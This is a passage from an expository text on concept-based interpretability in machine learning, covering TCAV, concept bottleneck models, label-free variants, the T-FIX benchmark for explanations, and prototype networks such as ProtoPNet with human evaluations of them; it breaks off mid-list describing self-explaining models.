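Nobody has a good formula for "striped", but anyone can collect pictures of striped things. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use such collections to ask whether a finished network depends on a concept. Their method, called testing with concept activation vectors or TCAV, works as follows for stripes and zebras:

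1. An analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer. If the layer has m neurons, each picture becomes a point in a space of m dimensions.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the striped pictures from the random ones. Its boundary is a flat surface. The arrow perpendicular to this surface, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector v.
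4. For each zebra picture, the analyst calculates how fast the network's zebra score rises as the activations move a tiny step in the direction of v.
5. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which the zebra score rises.

The quantity in step 4 is a directional derivative:

S = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the picture's list of activations, h is the part of the network that computes the zebra score from a, and ∇h(a) lists how fast the score changes with each activation.

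In a layer with only two neurons, v might be (0.6, 0.8). If the rates for one zebra picture are (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and more "stripedness" would raise the zebra score. If the rates for another picture are (1, −1), then S = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and more stripedness would lower the zebra score. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, so a concept that slightly raises the zebra score for every picture gets a TCAV score of 1.

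A linear classifier will find some boundary even between two sets of random pictures, so the resulting vector may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. The concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras in one layer but failed this test.

The method was applied to two standard image classifiers. As expected, red mattered for recognizing fire engines and stripes for recognizing zebras. The concept "female" mattered for recognizing aprons, although it was not among the networks' labels. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that the network relied on arms to recognize dumbbells.

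Because nobody knows for certain what these networks rely on, Kim and colleagues also built a case in which they could find out. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different proportions of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, and the accuracy showed how much each network had relied on the picture rather than the caption. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched these results.

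The examples define the concept, so it includes anything they have in common by accident. Kim and colleagues used photographs of chief executives as the examples and sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the resulting vector. The three most similar pictures showed pinstripes.

In a medical test of TCAV, a network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. TCAV showed that aneurysms mattered to the network's grade 1 predictions, although doctors associate them with a higher grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, which fits this result. The doctor who saw the result wanted the model to put less emphasis on aneurysms at grade 1. TCAV's main limit is that it can identify such a problem but provides no way to fix it.

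### Building the concepts into the model

A concept bottleneck model provides a way to make corrections. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues write its two stages as

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here g predicts the k concepts from the picture x, and f predicts the label ŷ from those k values. Almost any network can be given this form by resizing a layer to k neurons and adding a penalty during training whenever a neuron's value differs from the human label for its concept.

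There are three ways to train the two stages:

- In independent training, g learns concepts from pictures, and f learns labels from the true concept values. In use, f receives g's predictions, including errors that it never saw in training.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions. It can learn to give little weight to a concept that g detects badly.
- In joint training, both learn together by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. With a very small λ, the model behaves like an ordinary network and its "concepts" can drift away from their names. As λ grows, the result approaches that of sequential training.

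Koh and colleagues tested all three on knee X-rays and on the CUB birds. For the X-rays, a collection of 36,369 data points, the model had to predict ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and calcification, and use them to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. For the birds, it had to predict the 112 cleaned attributes and use them to pick one of 200 species.

| Training | Error in knee grade (lower is better) | Bird accuracy | Error in bird concepts |
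|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% | – |

The knee error is a root mean square, so the models were typically wrong by somewhat less than half a grade. The bottleneck did not increase this error, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. These X-rays were a favourable case, because radiologists use the same clinical findings to assign the grade. The birds were a harder test, and every bottleneck model was somewhat less accurate on them than the ordinary network.

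These results mattered in 2020 because earlier concept models had performed much worse than ordinary networks. They also suggested that it is better to teach a network the concepts than to look for them after training. Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers, much as TCAV does, to predict the bird attributes from the ordinary network's activations. The classifiers' average error was 9%, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. On the X-rays, they repeated this with the 2018 self-explaining model, which learns its own concepts, and it did no better than the ordinary network.

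Another experiment tested whether concepts protect a model from misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues cut out the birds and pasted each species onto its own type of scene, for example putting all robins against the sky. At test time they shuffled the scenes. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 37.3%, while the joint and independent models reached 51.8%. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that many species share an attribute such as "black wing", so the attribute appears against many backgrounds in training and the background is a poor clue to it. They don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give the same protection.

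### Correcting a concept by hand

The design is meant to allow intervention, in which a person replaces a predicted concept value and the model recomputes its prediction. Suppose the cardinal from the first section sits in shadow, and the encoder gives "red plumage" a score of only 0.2. The total for "cardinal" is then 0.40 − 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.60, below the 1.20 for "sparrow". A birdwatcher who can see that the bird is red, even without knowing its species, sets the score to 1. The total for "cardinal" rises to 2.20, and the label changes to cardinal.

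On the X-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted values with the radiologists' values in a fixed order. Correcting two of the ten findings lowered the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also improved accuracy on the birds substantially, but it took several. The researchers corrected related bird attributes together, such as all the possible wing colours, and chose the groups at random, which probably made many of the corrections irrelevant to the bird being classified.

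The independent model gained the most from corrections. Its second stage had learned from true concept values, which are what corrections supply. The sequential and joint models had learned from predicted values, which have a different distribution. A joint model that put too little weight on concepts during training got slightly worse when Koh and colleagues corrected its concept values. The usual explanation is leakage, meaning that the concept scores had carried extra information about the label and the correction erased it.

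These gains come from simulations in which a program stood in for the user and looked up the stored label, so it never got a wing colour wrong. Koh and colleagues describe the bird results as optimistic for this reason, and because they rest on the assumption that all birds of a species look alike.

An intervention also changes only the model's estimates, not the patient's condition. Swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, so correcting the swelling score can make the predicted grade more accurate even if reducing the swelling would not improve the knee.

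### When nobody has labelled the concepts

Concept bottleneck models need concept labels for the training pictures. Koh and colleagues suggest that labelling may add little work in medicine, where a doctor who already has to read an X-ray can note a few findings at the same time. For a general collection of photographs, nobody is already examining each picture, so labelling is a separate task.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, reduced the work required by adding a concept layer to a trained network. The concepts can come from a different, labelled dataset or from written descriptions. Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed the need for manual concept labels. In systems of this type, a language model typically proposes the concepts, and a vision-language model scores every image for each concept.

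The best-known vision-language model is CLIP, which was trained on a large number of pictures with captions. It turns a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, and its training makes the lists for a picture and its caption point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, while for (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0. A photograph's score for "red plumage" is the cosine between the photograph's list and the phrase's list. Nobody has to look at the photograph to calculate this score, so nobody has checked that it measures red plumage.

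Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a current system, called f-CBM, for inputs that combine a picture with text. For news articles in four categories (sports, music, food and technology), it works like this:

1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a language model, proposes concepts that could distinguish the categories, such as "athletic performance" and "championships". The final list has 195.
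2. CLIP scores each article's picture for every concept, and a separate text model scores its abstract. The sum of the two scores becomes the concept's "true" value.
3. A smaller or equally large copy of CLIP learns to predict these values and the category together, with an extra penalty on leakage.
4. The last layer adds up one contribution per concept. Each contribution follows a learned curve instead of a fixed weight, so "athletic performance" can count strongly towards sports up to some level and then stop adding anything.

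The table compares its accuracy when it uses the larger version of CLIP with the accuracy of an ordinary network and of the 2023 label-free method, which Moreau and colleagues adapted to the same inputs.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Label-free | f-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| News with pictures | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| AG News (text only) | 91.5% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| DBpedia (text only) | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
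| Birds, 15 species | 95.8% | 76.7% | 85.3% |

On text and news, using the concepts barely reduced accuracy, but telling sports from food is easy and many vocabularies would work. The bird results are more informative. The system lost 10.5 percentage points with only 15 species to choose from, even though Moreau and colleagues gave it a written description of each bird, generated from the bird's labelled attributes. The concepts in this test were 112 attributes chosen by people, so it did not test a language model's vocabulary either.

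On the news articles, f-CBM was the only system that kept improving as Moreau and colleagues corrected more of its concepts, while the label-free model hardly changed. The values they call "expert corrections" were CLIP's similarity scores from step 2, and no expert supplied them. The experiment therefore shows that f-CBM makes good use of CLIP's scores, which is weaker evidence than a gain from human corrections.

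*CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracies on the full set of 200 bird species, ranging from 74.31% for the 2023 label-free model to 86.73% for CBM-Suite, a 2026 system. The best concept models therefore now outperform the ordinary network of 2020, although ordinary networks have also improved. Karadag and colleagues also had five AI models rate the explanations, after checking such ratings against human preferences. CBM-Suite ranked third on the birds, and the highest-rated system had an accuracy of 76.92%, so choosing the most accurate model would have meant choosing lower-rated explanations.

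In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) object that language models usually propose concepts from the class names alone, without seeing the pictures. A list for "cardinal" then reflects what people write about cardinals, which may not be what is visible in the photographs. Their system has a model write a free-form caption for each picture and trains a classifier on the captions only. They then extract the concepts from the trained classifier. The concepts are still expressed in human language, but nobody has to choose them in advance.

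### Do language models explain themselves in expert terms?

Language models can also explain their answers in writing, without a concept layer. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such explanations include the considerations that experts use. It extends the FIX benchmark from groups of inputs to written explanations and covers seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine.

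Ten experts helped to define the criteria for each task. One criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that patients over 65 are more likely to deteriorate quickly. To save the experts' time, a language model first searched the literature and drafted lists of criteria. The experts then removed, added and revised items, but left about 90% of the drafts unchanged. The drafts may have been good, or experts may change little in a plausible list even when they would have written a different one themselves.

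A second language model, GPT-5-mini, scores each explanation. It splits the explanation into separate claims, merges repetitions, and gives zero to claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help explain the answer. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and rates each group as a complete match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0). A claim that belongs to several groups keeps its best rating. The final score is the average over all claims.

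Suppose a model predicts a high risk of sepsis and gives four reasons: a temperature of 102°F, a fast heart rate, an age of 37, and visible distress. The first two together fully match a criterion about signs of inflammation and get 1 each. The age matches no criterion and gets 0. The distress also gets 0, because the patient's record doesn't mention it. The explanation's score is the average, (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

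Havaldar and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were available in January 2026, each with four prompt styles. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores for each task.

| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Maps of matter in the universe | 0.626 | 0.907 |
| Supernovae and similar objects | 0.537 | 0.891 |
| Politeness | 0.641 | 0.898 |
| Emotion | 0.655 | 0.916 |
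| Gallbladder surgery | 0.506 | 0.772 |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.221 | 0.675 |
| Sepsis | 0.300 | 0.562 |

The medical scores are clearly lower. Asking the models to reason step by step or to question themselves did not reliably help. Havaldar and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between a model's accuracy on a task and its explanation score, so a correct answer is little evidence that a doctor would accept the stated reasons.

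The experts checked 10 to 20 examples per task and largely agreed with the automatic ratings. The rankings of the best and worst models also stayed much the same when two other models did the scoring, which matters because GPT-5-mini's own explanations were among those it scored.

T-FIX measures whether an explanation uses the concepts experts use, so a high score does not establish that the explanation is true of the model. In a concept bottleneck model, the prediction depends on the listed concepts by construction. A language model, however, can name temperature and heart rate because doctors do, even when its answer depended on something else in the record. A separate test would be needed to check whether the explanation describes what the answer depended on.

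### When experts have no word for it

The main objection to a fixed vocabulary is that a model may use patterns for which people have no words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts. If this is right, explaining a network in existing words will always distort it to some degree. Been Kim also worked on both TCAV and concept bottleneck models.

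"We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary" proposes inventing words, some to name a machine's concepts so that people can learn them and others to teach human concepts to the machine. In its demonstration, a language model learned one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied. These are useful controls, but people already have the ideas of length and variety, so the demonstration doesn't show that a person can learn a concept that only the machine had.

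*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) suggests less drastic ways to extend a vocabulary. The system could highlight the part of a picture that influenced it and ask the user to name what is there. If the user has no name for it, the system could teach a new term using techniques from tutoring software. Both methods require the system to detect that a concept is missing, which can be particularly difficult, according to the paper.

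Defenders of fixed vocabularies can reply that users can still correct a model that uses one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues count this among the main benefits of their approach, because a user who sees that the model relies on a misleading concept can edit the model. The doctor who wanted less emphasis on aneurysms could have reduced it in a bottleneck model. For someone who has to act on a prediction, the ability to make such corrections may be more useful than a complete account of the network in unfamiliar terms.

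I think the reply is good for bottleneck models but poor for TCAV. A network analyzed with TCAV can use any pattern, named or not, so the analyst may test a hundred concepts and miss the one that matters. In a bottleneck model without leakage, a pattern outside the vocabulary can affect the prediction only through the listed concepts, so missing concepts reduce the model's accuracy instead of making its explanation wrong.

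Corrections can't recover that accuracy, however. If two species of sparrow have the same values for all 112 attributes, the model can't tell them apart even when every value is right. Koh and colleagues consider adding a direct path from the picture to the label to supply information the concepts lack. But the direct path might also carry information about wing colour, and correcting the wing colour score would then no longer correct everything the model had inferred from the wing.

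## Prototypes taken from examples

An example can explain a prediction even when nobody has a word for what it shows. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, mention types of breast tissue that are hard to describe and have no name. A radiologist can still judge whether a patch of such tissue looks like an earlier case. This is the main argument for treating resemblance to known cases as the most natural unit of explanation. Explaining by resemblance also fits how some experts already work, since radiologists compare suspected tumours with typical images of tumours, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *This Looks Like That*.

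Another advantage of building the comparison into the network is that the distances to stored examples that explain a prediction are the same ones the network used to compute it. By contrast, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) warn in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* that someone who explains a finished network from outside can easily produce several convincing explanations that contradict each other.

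### Why pixel distance is not enough

In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's formula, hᵢ(x) = ‖x − zᵢ‖, the score is the Euclidean distance between the input x and the example zᵢ. A larger score means less resemblance, so an example that should count in favour of a label needs a negative relevance.

The formula works badly on raw pixels. For example, a black picture (all zeros) might contain a white vertical line (ones) one pixel wide and 20 pixels long. Moving the line one column to the right changes 40 pixels, so the distance is √40, or about 6.3. Erasing the line changes only 20 pixels, so the distance is √20, or about 4.5. By this measure, the original picture is closer to an empty picture than to one with the line moved over by one column.

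Li and colleagues measure distances between learned descriptions of the pictures. In their network for MNIST digits, an encoder compresses the 784 pixels into 40 numbers, and each of the 15 prototypes is also a list of 40 numbers. The network calculates the squared distance from the encoded digit to every prototype, and each label's score is a weighted sum of these distances.

In the simplest version, each label has one prototype with a weight of −1. If a digit is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the prototype for "3" and 2.0 from the one for "8", the scores are −0.5 and −2.0, so the network predicts "3". A decoder, which learns to rebuild digits from their 40 numbers, can turn each prototype into a picture.

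Training minimises a weighted sum of four quantities:

- the classification error
- the error in rebuilding the digits
- the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training digit, which keeps the prototypes close to real digits
- the average squared distance from each training digit to the nearest prototype, which makes the prototypes cover all the data

The network classified handwritten digits with 99.22% accuracy, compared with 99.23% for a similar network without prototypes. But handwritten digits are easy to classify, and Chen and colleagues report that the decoder fails to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. A prototype of a whole picture also can't show which part of a bird mattered to the classification.

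### How ProtoPNet compares parts

Chen and colleagues' own network, ProtoPNet, has no decoder. It compares parts of a picture with parts of real training photographs. For a bird, it works like this:

1. The backbone turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes one patch.
2. The model has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, or 2,000 in total. Each is a list of the same length as a cell.
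3. For each prototype, the model calculates the squared distance d² to every cell and converts it into a similarity.
4. It keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.
5. Each species' score is a weighted sum of these highest similarities.

The conversion in step 3 is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose ε is 0.0001. A near patch with d² = 0.01 has a similarity of log(1.01/0.0101) = log 100, or about 4.61. A far patch with d² = 4 has a similarity of log(5/4.0001), or about 0.22. An exact copy of the prototype would get the maximum, 9.21. The formula thus reverses the direction of the distance, and a high score now means that the part is present.

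Training has three stages, the first of which trains the backbone and the prototypes together. During this stage, each prototype's weight is fixed at 1 for its own species and −0.5 for all others, and the loss adds two terms to the classification error. Suppose that, in a photograph of a cardinal, the smallest squared distance from any patch to any cardinal prototype is 0.3, and the smallest to any other species' prototype is 0.5. The clustering loss is 0.3, which training reduces. The separation loss is the negative of the second distance, −0.5, so reducing it moves the patches away from the other species' prototypes.

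The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the description of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so people can look at the patch that the prototype describes. Chen and colleagues prove that confident correct predictions stay correct after this step if the prototypes move only a little.

The third stage adjusts the weights, with a penalty that pulls those set to −0.5 towards zero. Without the penalty, the model could classify by exclusion, labelling a photograph a cardinal partly because it doesn't look like a sparrow.

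For one red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of a woodpecker's head, and the wing 4.392 to a prototype of a wing. With weights of 1, the two similarities would add 10.891 to the score for that species. This is the general formula, with the similarity as the concept score and the weight as a relevance that stays the same for every picture.

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with six backbones on cropped bird photographs. Its accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points above the ordinary network's to 3.5 points below it. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy, but the explanation then draws on three times as many prototypes.

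### What looks alike to the network

Such explanations assume that the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person sees them as similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) state this assumption in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* and test, on ProtoPNets with three different backbones, whether each kind of similarity implies the other.

To find patches that are similar only by the network's measure, they started with correctly classified photographs in which a prototype matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They searched for a small change to the pixels that would lower the similarity at the head and raise it at the stomach, without changing any colour value by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. In their examples, the altered photograph looks the same to a person and the label is still correct, but the head prototype now matches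 the stomach. In one case, the similarity at the stomach was higher than the original similarity at the head.

For the other direction, they used JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves faint traces. They compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left the other 100 alone. They compared compressed and uncompressed copies of the same test photographs. The copies look almost identical to a person, but the similarity to the best-matching prototype fell sharply for the uncompressed copy. Accuracy fell too, so the network had been using the compression traces to recognise species, even though its explanations showed parts of birds.

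The noise experiment matters less in practice than the JPEG problem, because somebody has to compute the noise on purpose. The JPEG problem could arise by accident, for example if most images of one disease come from a hospital that compresses its files. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images makes ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. They don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general.

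### What people make of the matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, put the assumption to people. They recruited crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test and showed them explanations from ProtoPNet and several successors. The pictures came from collections of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. The study had three parts:

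- **Prototypes.** Workers saw two prototypes from different models and chose the one that marked a relevant part of the animal or car. They could also choose both or neither.
- **Matches.** Workers saw two pairs of pictures, each with a prototype and the region it had matched in a new photograph. They chose the pair whose regions were conceptually closer, or both or neither.
- **Predictions.** Workers saw the ten prototypes with the highest similarities, along with each one's relative similarity and a number that stood for its class. They guessed which class the model had predicted.

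| Model | Acceptable prototypes | Close matches | Predictions guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

The middle column is the most damaging for prototypes. Davoodi and colleagues chose the prototypes that mattered most to each prediction, and for every model people judged fewer than half of the matches to be close. Almost all of TesNet's prototypes were acceptable on their own, but most of its matches still failed. The percentages are approximate, since ProtoPNet's varied from 31% to 49% depending on which model it was compared with.

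Davoodi and colleagues attribute the poor matches to the training objective. The model can label a photograph correctly as long as the photograph is closer to the correct class's prototype than to the others, even if it doesn't look much like any of them. When they gave TesNet a single prototype for each of seven classes of cats and dogs, it still reached about 88% accuracy, with very poor matches. Using fewer prototypes makes an explanation easier to read, but here it made the prototypes less meaningful.

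Workers could have reached the 96% in the last column without understanding the pictures, so it may not be strong evidence in ProtoPNet's favour. If seven of the ten prototypes carry the class number 12, then 12 is a good guess. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which the top ten prototypes alone gave the same prediction as the full model. On the birds, this was true for just 12% of ProtoPool's predictions. ProtoPool shares each prototype among several classes, which also makes the class numbers harder to count.

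Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, ran a smaller study with 15 people and ten everyday classes from ImageNet. Participants found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's totally useful for identifying the class. Yet they guessed the class correctly 98% of the time from ProtoPNet's prototypes, compared with 55% for ProtoTree's. ProtoPNet can score well on the guessing task despite having few useful prototypes because, with ten possible answers, one prototype that shows an entire snowmobile is enough, even if most of the others show snow. This would be harder with similar classes, such as two species of sparrow.

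The way ProtoPNet displays its matches adds to the confusion. ProtoPNet stretches the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a rectangle around the highest values. Davoodi and colleagues found rectangles that included part of the bird although the high values lay in the background, so in their own study they outlined the high values instead. Outlines are still imprecise because, as Sinhamahapatra and colleagues point out, the value in each cell depends on a much larger area of the photograph than the cell covers.

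### Several pictures for one prototype

A single patch also doesn't show which of its properties matter. If the patch shows a blue wing with white bars, the network may have matched the colour, the bars or the outline. Ma and colleagues address this with ProtoConcepts, where each prototype is a ball instead of a single point, meaning it covers all descriptions within a certain distance of a centre. Every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity, so all the training patches in it represent the prototype equally well. People can compare several of them to work out what they have in common.

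One example from Ma and colleagues is the male ruby-throated hummingbird. ProtoPNet explains its prediction with a patch that shows a red throat, so a reader would naturally conclude that the red throat mattered to the prediction. In the ProtoConcepts version, some patches for a similar prototype show a red throat and others a grey one. Ma and colleagues infer that the prototype represents the grey head and its transition to the white breast. The example shows how easily a single picture can suggest the wrong property, although it doesn't establish what ProtoPNet's patch represented, because the ProtoConcepts network was trained separately.

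Larger balls contain more patches, but the patches may have little in common. Training therefore penalizes large balls, and another term draws several prototypes towards each training photograph so that the balls aren't empty. Accuracy hardly changes. With one backbone it was 80.7%, compared with 80.1% for ProtoPNet.

Ma and colleagues tested the idea by showing crowdworkers ten bird photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the prototypes for the two species the model rated most likely, without the probabilities, and guessed which species the model had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, compared with 50% for random guessing. The difference between the two models is statistically significant, and ProtoPNet's result is not significantly better than chance.

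This is far below the 96% that Davoodi and colleagues measured for the same model. The tasks differ, since Ma and colleagues always made people choose between the two most likely species. But their participants also had no class numbers to count, so they had to rely on the pictures, as prototype explanations are supposed to let people do. The result of 62.1% is a real but modest improvement, and it comes from only ten photographs.

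### Prototypes that repeat each other

ProtoPNet assigns ten prototypes to every species, but they often show the same thing. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that five of the ten for the western grebe showed its neck. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a species with six of its ten prototypes on nearly identical wing patterns. For the American goldfinch, five of the ten fall on the background.

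Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on artificial pictures from three classes, each with two geometric shapes that appeared in no other class. The network had two prototypes per class, so it could have learned one for each shape, but the two prototypes in each class turned out similar. One shape was enough to identify the class, and training did not reward the network for learning the other.

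*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connects this "prototype collapse" to a known effect called neural collapse. Late in training, a classifier's descriptions of all the pictures in one class converge towards a single average, so prototypes that follow them end up at the same point. This is an idealised limit, since the prototypes of a real ProtoPNet overlap heavily but aren't all identical.

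To fix this, they require the prototypes of each class to have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are allowed, but two copies of (1, 0) are not. A patch's similarity to a prototype is now the square of their dot product, so a patch described by (3, 4) has a similarity of 3² = 9 to the first prototype and 4² = 16 to the second. Training can also reduce a prototype's weight to exactly zero, and most bird photographs end up with three active prototypes. Perpendicular prototypes can still respond to the same place in the picture, so Jia and colleagues add penalties that discourage overlap and make each prototype respond mainly to a small area.

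With one of the backbones, this model reached 88.4% on the birds, compared with 84.0% for ProtoPNet and 85.1% for the plain backbone. However, the link to examples is weaker because the prototypes are no longer patches of real photographs. The model looks up the training patch with the strongest response afterwards. Squaring also ignores the sign, so a patch described by (−3, −4) gets the same similarities as (3, 4) although it points in the opposite direction.

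Jia and colleagues asked fifty participants to rate the explanations on the variety of parts and on whether the evidence was sufficient and concise. The new model scored higher than ProtoPNet and TesNet. The ratings measure impressions, and participants did not have to predict the model's output.

Lin and Wright's network has ten attention heads, components that each combine information from across the picture in a different way. Each head has one prototype per species. A further penalty discourages matches in the background, but it needs an outline of the bird in each training photograph.

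They evaluate the result with two automatic scores, coverage and diversity. Coverage is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of prototypes that fall on a labelled body part and R is the share of body parts that have a prototype. If half the prototypes fall on a body part but they cover only a fifth of the parts, coverage is 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. Diversity is higher when prototypes overlap less and are spread more evenly over the parts.

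| | Accuracy on birds | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.13% | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| Lin and Wright's model | 81.69% | 0.596 | 0.427 |

Both scores depend only on where the prototypes fall. A prototype on the wing counts as covering the wing even if a person would see no resemblance between the two wings. Lin and Wright did not test their model with people.

Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, compute the prototypes only after an ordinary network has been trained. They use k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the network's descriptions of each class's pictures into groups. The average of each group becomes a prototype, and a new picture gets the label of the nearest one. On the birds, this method was 78.6% accurate, almost the same as the original network's 79.1%. ProtoPNet reached only 66.4% in their comparison, although Chen and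 colleagues had reported 79.2% for it with the same type of backbone on cropped photographs.

Boubekki and Clemmensen also measured how closely the prototypes match the data in direction. ProtoPNet's prototypes had an average cosine of 0.98 with pictures of their own species and 0.97 with all other pictures. For the k-means prototypes, the figures were 0.87 and 0.45. ProtoPNet's figures are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because it compares distances, not directions. Its descriptions also contain only numbers between 0 and 1, so they all point in broadly similar directions. This study did not include a test with people either.

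None of these three 2026 papers repeats the test that the earlier models failed, in which people judge whether a prototype and its match look alike. Evaluation is also limited in medical imaging. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101 papers that use prototypes in this field. Many use them for other purposes, such as learning from a few labelled scans. Only 26 give explicit explanations based on parts or cases, and four of those test whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

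### Which similarities are enough

ProtoPNet's explanations usually show the ten prototypes with the highest similarities, but ten is arbitrary. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, work on "abductive" explanations, which list enough similarities to guarantee the prediction. The label must stay the same for any values of the unlisted similarities within the limits that the list implies.

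Suppose a model has three prototypes for cardinals, with similarities of 5, 4 and 1 to a photograph, and three for sparrows, with similarities of 2, 1.5 and 0.5. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other. If we list the similarities from highest to lowest, any similarity not yet listed must lie between zero and the last one listed.

| Similarities listed | Cardinal scores at least | Sparrow scores at most | Guaranteed? |
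|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | no |
| 5, 4 | 9 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | no |
| 5, 4, 2 | 9 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | yes |

The similarity to a sparrow prototype completes the guarantee. It shows that no sparrow prototype has a similarity above 2, a limit that an explanation made only of cardinal prototypes would leave out.

Real models need much longer lists. For ProtoPNet on the birds, Soria and colleagues needed 314 similarities on average, with a standard deviation of 218. TesNet needed 58, and PIP-Net, in which most prototypes have no influence on most classes, needed 18. Davoodi and colleagues found that most of ProtoPNet's predictions stay the same when only the top ten prototypes remain, so the predictions don't normally depend on 314 of them. A guarantee needs a longer list because it has to hold for every value that the unlisted similarities could have.

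Geometry can narrow those values further. If a patch is 1 away from prototype A, and A is 5 away from prototype B, then the patch must be between 4 and 6 away from B. Its close match with A therefore rules out a close match with B. Explanations of this type list pairs of patches and prototypes, with an average of 1,950 pairs for ProtoPNet on the birds. A more precise version, which uses the intersection of spheres around several prototypes, reduced the average to 1,349 pairs but took about 41 minutes per explanation.

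A list of 1,349 pairs is too long for people to read, so for now these guarantees are more useful for checking a model than for explaining it. They also cover only the step from similarities to label. Hoffmann and colleagues made a head prototype match a bird's stomach in a photograph that the model still labelled correctly, and the method behind these guarantees could produce a valid one for that label.

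## Concepts found in the data and named afterwards

A vocabulary fixed in advance can leave out patterns that the network relies on and include concepts that no network could detect. De Santis and colleagues found the second problem in concepts that language models had generated for skin lesions, including "warm to the touch", which a photograph cannot show. Prototypes avoid this problem because they come from training images, but each one depends on a single patch or a small collection of patches. Another option is to search for patterns that recur across many inputs and name them afterwards.

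Chess provides a good argument for finding concepts first and naming them afterwards. Schut and colleagues (2025, cited by De Santis and colleagues) extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, who would presumably not have included them in a list written beforehand. This is also better evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts than Hewitt and colleagues' tests of invented words for length and variety.

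### Learning the concepts along with the labels

For images, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained the concept encoder together with the rest of the model. Training minimised a sum of three quantities:

- the classification error
- λ times the penalty that keeps the relevances stable
- ξ times the error in rebuilding the picture from its k concept scores

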